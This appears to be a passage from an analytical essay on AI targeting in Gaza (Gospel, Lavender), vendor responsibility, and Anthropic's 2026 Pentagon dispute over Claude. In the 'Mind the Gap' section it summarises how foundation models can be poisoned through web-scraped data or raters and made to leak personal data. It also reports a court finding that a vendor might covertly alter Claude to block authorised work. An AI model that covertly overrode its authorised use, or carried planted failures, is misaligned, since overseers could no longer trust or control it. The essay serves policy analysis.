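The testimony in *NAZA* supports the argument about authorisation better than the argument about numbing. The officer who heard families in their homes before he cleared the strikes knew a great deal about the people he killed, whereas one would expect officers numbed by screens and scores to know little. Asked why he did it, he said, according to +972 Magazine, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." The directors report virtually no acts of refusal. This is authorisation in Kelman's original sense, where the authority is a commander with a purpose.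 The film is weak evidence for Renic and Schwarz's view that the computer itself becomes an authority.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that Renic and Schwarz are ambivalent about comparing machines with people. They sometimes call the comparison unproductive, but at other times they seem to assume that machines would always do worse. If they think killing by computer is wrong whatever the results, then a lower death toll could not justify it. But if they think it is wrong because it leads to more death, they need the comparison they call unproductive.

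*Crimes of Dispassion* answers that people often fail to show restraint, but that an autonomous weapon lacks the capacity for it. That answer doesn't apply to Lavender, because the officers could have refused. For Gaza, Schwarz needs the claim about results, which she makes in *ELKE SCHWARTZ*, an interview for the magazine Tank. She told Whittaker that bombs and missiles still do most of the damage, but that AI-enabled weapons have brought "a greater tolerance for violence". This may well be true, but to show it one would have to separate the effect of the software from that of a government that wanted to hit back hard after the attack of 7 October.

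### Whether AI or policy caused the scale

Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders supplied the intent and AI "supplied the means". He says that without the tools, the army could not have killed on this scale or given the killing legal approval in its strike rooms. He notes that a month after Halevi told Netanyahu he was short of targets, the army announced that it had struck 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

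This claim is too strong if it covers mass killing in general. Renic and Schwarz cite estimates of violent deaths in Vietnam that start at 1.1 million, and that war was fought without machine learning. Ben Daniel is more convincing about one kind of killing, the bombing of thousands of suspected junior militants at home with their families. An army needs names, addresses and alerts for this in quantities that analysts could hardly produce by hand. Even so, it isn't clear what would have happened without the software. Halevi might have kept telling the prime minister that he had run out of targets, or the army might have brought down buildings anyway, as Netanyahu reportedly asked.

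The timing of the strikes also counts against giving AI most of the blame. The army struck about 860 targets a day in the first 100 hours and, by its own figures, averaged about 370 a day over the following month. Officers reportedly received blanket permission to use Lavender's lists only about two weeks in, after the fastest bombing was over. The Gospel could still have contributed to the early bombing by helping to fill the target bank the army started with.

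In the 2021 war, the army already had the Gospel and a similar scoring tool, yet it struck less than a third as many targets a day as it later did. So the tools were not enough to produce that increase. The IDF says that its wider war aims, including the complete dismantling of Hamas, dictated the scope and pace of its attacks. Sylvia writes that the rate of civilian deaths later fell, mainly because of international pressure. There is no sign that the army stopped using its AI tools then, so the fall is better evidence that policy caused the harm than that software did.

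Zhanpei Fang, a doctoral student who works on deep learning, argues in *Ghost in a rhetorical machine*, an essay for the online magazine Reboot, that even asking how well the AI worked is a distraction. Fang says that people had already made the choices when they collected and labelled the data, and that talk of intelligent machines lets officers and politicians pretend to hand over responsibility. On this view, a lower error rate would change nothing, and it hardly matters whether the army really used the systems.

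Fang is right that the critics' horror at the machine can serve the army's interests, by making a decision to bomb family homes look like a technical fault. One of Abraham's sources rejected that excuse, saying that when a three-year-old girl dies in a home in Gaza, someone in the army has decided that the strike was worth her death. But it still matters whether the army used the systems. Fang quotes the report that the Gospel "allows" strikes on homes on a massive scale, and emphasizes the word "allows". If the software allows something that the army could not otherwise do, it is part of the cause, whoever is to blame.

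Sylvia avoids this problem by separating cause from blame. In RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, he at first doubted that the Gospel was as capable as reported. After the reports on Lavender challenged many of his assumptions, he concluded that the army had used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than to refine it. He still holds that any failures "must be blamed solely on human choices". That position is compatible with thinking that those choices would have killed fewer people without the software.

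It may be a mistake to look for AI's exact share of the deaths, because the civilian toll is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians each one kills. In a hypothetical campaign, 100 strikes kill one civilian each. Software that makes 400 strikes possible would add 300 deaths, and looser rules that triple the deaths per strike would add 200. With both changes, 400 strikes would kill three civilians each, which adds 1,100 deaths, 600 more than the two separate increases combined. Rosen says that nobody knows how much of the real toll AI accounts for. Even complete records would not show how to divide the deaths that required both changes between software and policy.

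Records could still settle much of the argument. For each strike, the army presumably knows whether a person or a program first proposed the target, how long each stage took, which limit on civilian deaths applied and how many civilians it expected to kill. If the number of strikes and deaths jumped when the limits changed while the tools stayed the same, that would support Fang and Sylvia. If units with Lavender struck far more homes than units without it under the same limits, that would support Ben Daniel. Testing Mimran and Dahan's defence would require knowing what share of recommendations the target room rejected, and why. Rosen says that the army acted on about half of the 100 targets a day it produced in 2021, but it may have lacked the time or aircraft to strike the rest rather than rejected them.

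Testing for automation bias would require an experiment. The army could add names it knows to be wrong to the list, then give some officers 20 seconds for each name and others half an hour. If the officers with half an hour approved the wrong names nearly as often as the others, Schwarz's worry about trust in computers would be justified. If they caught most of the wrong names, commanders could simply give officers more time.

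## Whether AI vendors share responsibility

The Israeli army apparently built the Gospel and Lavender itself. Critics of vendors (companies that supply militaries with AI models, cloud computing or related services) therefore usually make the narrower charge that commercial products processed the intelligence the targets were based on.

### What the commercial tools did

The main evidence is an Associated Press investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). The reporters drew on internal company data and interviews with current and former Israeli officials and company employees. They found that the Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI reached nearly 200 times its pre-war level in March 2024. The data the army stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

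An Israeli intelligence officer said the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. He used it to search huge amounts of text, for example to find a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Azure could also find people giving each other directions, which the army then cross-referenced with its own AI systems to pinpoint locations. The army bought OpenAI's models through Azure, but it is unclear from the data which ones.

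So commercial tools helped locate people, and officers could check Azure's material against the army's targeting systems and vice versa. None of this shows that Microsoft's or OpenAI's software proposed a target or classified anyone as a militant. The 200-fold increase is hard to interpret without the pre-war figure, which could have been very small. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but Mednick and colleagues don't say whose software produced the translations.

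OpenAI replied that it has no partnership with the Israeli army. If true, that still doesn't rule out the army using its models through Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft declined to comment at the time. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence to date that the army had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

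Three months later, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' intercepted calls on Azure. Microsoft began another review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance of civilians and didn't mention targeting. He said cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Amnesty International notes that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, some for military purposes.

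### The argument and its premises

Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) announced a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses and international crimes by Israeli government bodies. The reasoning behind such demands is roughly this:

1. The vendor's product contributed to unlawful harm.
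2. The vendor knew this, or should have known.
3. The vendor could have refused the customer or limited the use.
4. So the vendor shares responsibility for the harm.

The usual objection to the first premise is that the tools are general-purpose, and few people would blame the maker of a word processor for an order that an officer typed on it. But a general-purpose tool can still do a specific job. If an army kills a man after finding his house because software translated a call that no analyst would otherwise have read, the translation contributed to his death. The comparison with a word processor also weakens the more a vendor's engineers adapt and maintain a product for an army, and vendors often stay involved after the sale. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), predicts that many military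 AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use.

The bigger gap in the premise is whether the strikes were unlawful. A translated call might lead to a lawful strike on a rocket crew. No public evidence links a Microsoft or OpenAI product to a particular unlawful strike in Gaza.

Vendors can dispute the second premise by saying that they don't see what a military customer does, especially on classified systems. Microsoft did not look at the ministry's content in its review, and Smith thanked The Guardian for reporting based on sources with information the company couldn't access. Yet Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages supported parts of the newspaper's report, and internal company information also showed the surge in AI use. Microsoft couldn't read the calls without breaking its promise of privacy, but it had reason to ask about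 them long before August 2025.

The objection to the third premise is that another supplier would step in. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the exposure. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the army responded to The Guardian. The digital rights group EFF says Amazon never acknowledged the group's request for information.

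If the data did go to Amazon, Microsoft's withdrawal may not have protected anyone. That matters a great deal to a campaigner deciding where to apply pressure, but less to the question of blame, since a pharmacist who knowingly sells poison to a murderer is still to blame even if another pharmacy would have sold it. The objection that a military can switch vendors is also weaker when only a handful of companies can store data on this scale or offer the best models. A limit that all of them kept would be hard to avoid.

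Another reply is that the law of war binds states. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, says that states, not industry, are ultimately responsible for respecting that law, and that industry does not necessarily give compliance the same priority. This is a good reason not to let a vendor's engineers decide what is lawful, but it doesn't show that a vendor may ignore what its customer does.

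### Whether the models are fit for the job

Someone could accept all of these defences and still oppose selling these models for war. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial foundation models may be unfit for military intelligence and targeting, however well the vendor behaves. They acknowledge that the Gospel and Lavender are not foundation models, but treat them as a precedent for what happens when an army relies on error-prone predictions about people.

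Khlaaf and colleagues base part of their argument on the personal data in foundation models. Vendors train these models partly on information about civilians that they scrape from the web or buy from brokers. The same information can help an army identify and watch people. An enemy may be able to extract some of it by querying the model, and the researchers found no reliable way to prevent this.

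They also argue that nobody can secure such a model to military standards. An attacker can plant malicious examples on web pages that developers later collect as training data. A worker hired to rate a model's answers can teach it to fail in chosen cases. Engineers who build military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, which means documenting everything that went into the system. Nobody has such a record for a model trained on a large part of the web by thousands of people. An army could train its own model from scratch, but they say this would not fix the inaccuracy.

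The paper is from October 2024, and parts of it are out of date. It discusses military uses of commercial models largely as proposals, but the Associated Press documented actual uses four months later. Its claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is much too strong for the models of 2026. However, a model that is better at unfamiliar problems in general may still confuse a militant with his cousin in an intercepted call.

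Even small error rates matter when AI transcribes calls. Mednick and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper model can make up text, including violent rhetoric. At a hypothetical rate of one invented incriminating statement per 10,000 calls, a million calls would produce 100 false transcripts, which an officer could catch only by also listening to the recordings.

More recent evidence on reliability is general. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (June 2026) says that new military technologies, including AI, often increase risks and cause significant harm rather than making battlefields safer for civilians. An error rate for current models on real intercepts would be more useful, but armies have little reason to publish one.

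A vendor is careless if it knows that its product outputs words no one said and sells it for intelligence work without a clear warning, even if it shares none of its customer's aims. If the army also knows and skips the checks, the army bears most of the blame.

### Moral, corporate and criminal responsibility

To say that a company "shares responsibility" can mean that it deserves blame, that it failed in a duty, or that one of its managers committed a crime. These claims need very different evidence.

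| Standard | Applies to | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Companies and people | They contributed to a wrong, and knew or were careless |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Companies | They failed to look for, prevent or respond to abuses linked to their products |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | People | They assisted a crime for the purpose of facilitating it |
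| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d) | People | They intentionally contributed to a group's crime, either to further its criminal activity or knowing that it intended the crime |

The Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not binding law, but they fit the public evidence best. Critics can use them to ask what checks Microsoft made when an army at war suddenly used far more of its AI, and why it announced a review only after journalists had published the figures. To ask this, they don't need to trace a product to a particular strike or prove what a manager intended.

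Criminal complicity is much harder to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lets the court try people but not companies, so a prosecutor would have to charge an executive or an engineer. *Of Code and Consequence*, a paper on AI and international criminal law, says a proposal to include companies failed during the treaty negotiations. The paper also mentions the Zyklon B case, in which a British military court in 1946 convicted two managers of a firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, on the charge that they knew what the gas was for.

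Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers someone who provides the means for a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A manager who sells cloud storage for profit, and would rather nobody misused it, doesn't obviously have that purpose. Under Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributions to a group's crime, knowledge can be enough, but the contributor must know that the group intends to commit the crime. Reading that many civilians have died in an army's strikes is not the same as knowing this, because some of those strikes may have been lawful.

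Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to use Article 25(3)(d) against developers as well as commanders. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. In 2014 the court convicted him as an accessory to crimes committed during an attack on the village of Bogoro because he had provided weapons and support, though he had not carried out the crimes himself. Scharf and Bazzy argue that developers who know a system carries a substantial risk of unlawful harm, and go ahead anyway, could be similarly liable.

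This would lower the standard from knowing what a group intends to knowing about a risk. It is better read as a proposal than as a description of the law. Scharf and Bazzy's comparison between Katanga's role and the software's is also loose. Katanga helped to organise a particular attack by fighters he knew. No court can try software, and the people who supplied it would usually know far less than he did.

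*Contemporary accomplices?*, an October 2026 post on the ICRC's law blog, raises the question of whether providers of AI targeting systems share responsibility. A prosecutor would have a better chance against these providers than against a company that sells data storage, because they at least know that their product helps choose targets, though they might still believe the targets are lawful.

### Investors and military norms

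Schwarz thinks vendors influence armies long before anyone chooses a target. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), she examines the growing role of venture capital in defence. Venture capitalists fund many start-ups in the hope that a few will grow enormously, and "blitzscaling" is Silicon Valley's word for putting rapid growth ahead of efficiency. Schwarz argues that companies funded this way need armies to buy new technology quickly and in bulk, so they and their backers push for looser procurement rules and stress urgent threats that they say only their products can meet. Armies may then also come to see speed and scale as virtues and caution as an obstacle.

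This gives a motive for the haste she criticises in targeting, and vendors have relaxed their rules. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. But Google is a public company that doesn't depend on venture capital, so competition and government demand could explain its decision just as well. Anthropic did take venture capital, yet it turned down a demand from the Pentagon in 2026.

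### Claude in the Iran war

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. On 24 February, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses", and it refused. Hegseth publicly told the Pentagon on 27 February to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records, and the school in Minab was bombed the next day.

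Press reports said that the Pentagon was using Claude in the war with Iran through Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir. In *Code of War*, Bechrakis (2026) writes that AI helped American and Israeli forces analyse intelligence and shorten the kill chain from days to hours. Bechrakis adds that Claude reportedly supported operations linked to Iran, but doesn't name any strike that it helped to plan.

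Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance would not have stopped this use. If analysts use Claude to sort intelligence and a person approves each target, Claude is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. The surveillance ban didn't protect Iranians because it covered only Americans. An army could use Claude to produce a list like Lavender's, have a person spend 20 seconds on each name and stay within both limits, as long as that counted as human approval. Anthropic's refusal shows that a vendor can turn down contract terms even when refusing hurts the company, but it doesn't remove Anthropic's responsibility for the uses it allowed.

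A vendor also has trouble enforcing the limits it does set. If the limits exist only in a contract, the vendor has to trust a customer whose classified work it may not be able to see. It could build them into the model, but the Pentagon considers a vendor's ability to do that a danger. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington agreed on 25 September, ruling that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. This resembles the worry about hidden tampering in *Mind the Gap*, except that here the vendor is the one suspected of tampering.

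The Pentagon could replace Claude, but not quickly. On 6 March it ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, by 2 September. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still under way. A vendor that refuses therefore has some bargaining power, because it can cause months of inconvenience even if another company eventually takes the work.

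Much then depends on the replacement vendor's terms. Bechrakis says that OpenAI stated after public criticism that its systems should not directly facilitate lethal targeting. If this rule applies to the Pentagon and covers recommending targets, it is stricter on decision support than either of Anthropic's limits. But outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon follows it, and OpenAI has changed its rules before.

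The legal dispute is still open. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, which led to two cases, as the company explains in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, a judge blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". In September, the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

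Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thought the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. A win would protect Anthropic from this designation, but the Pentagon could still buy AI from a company that accepts any lawful use.
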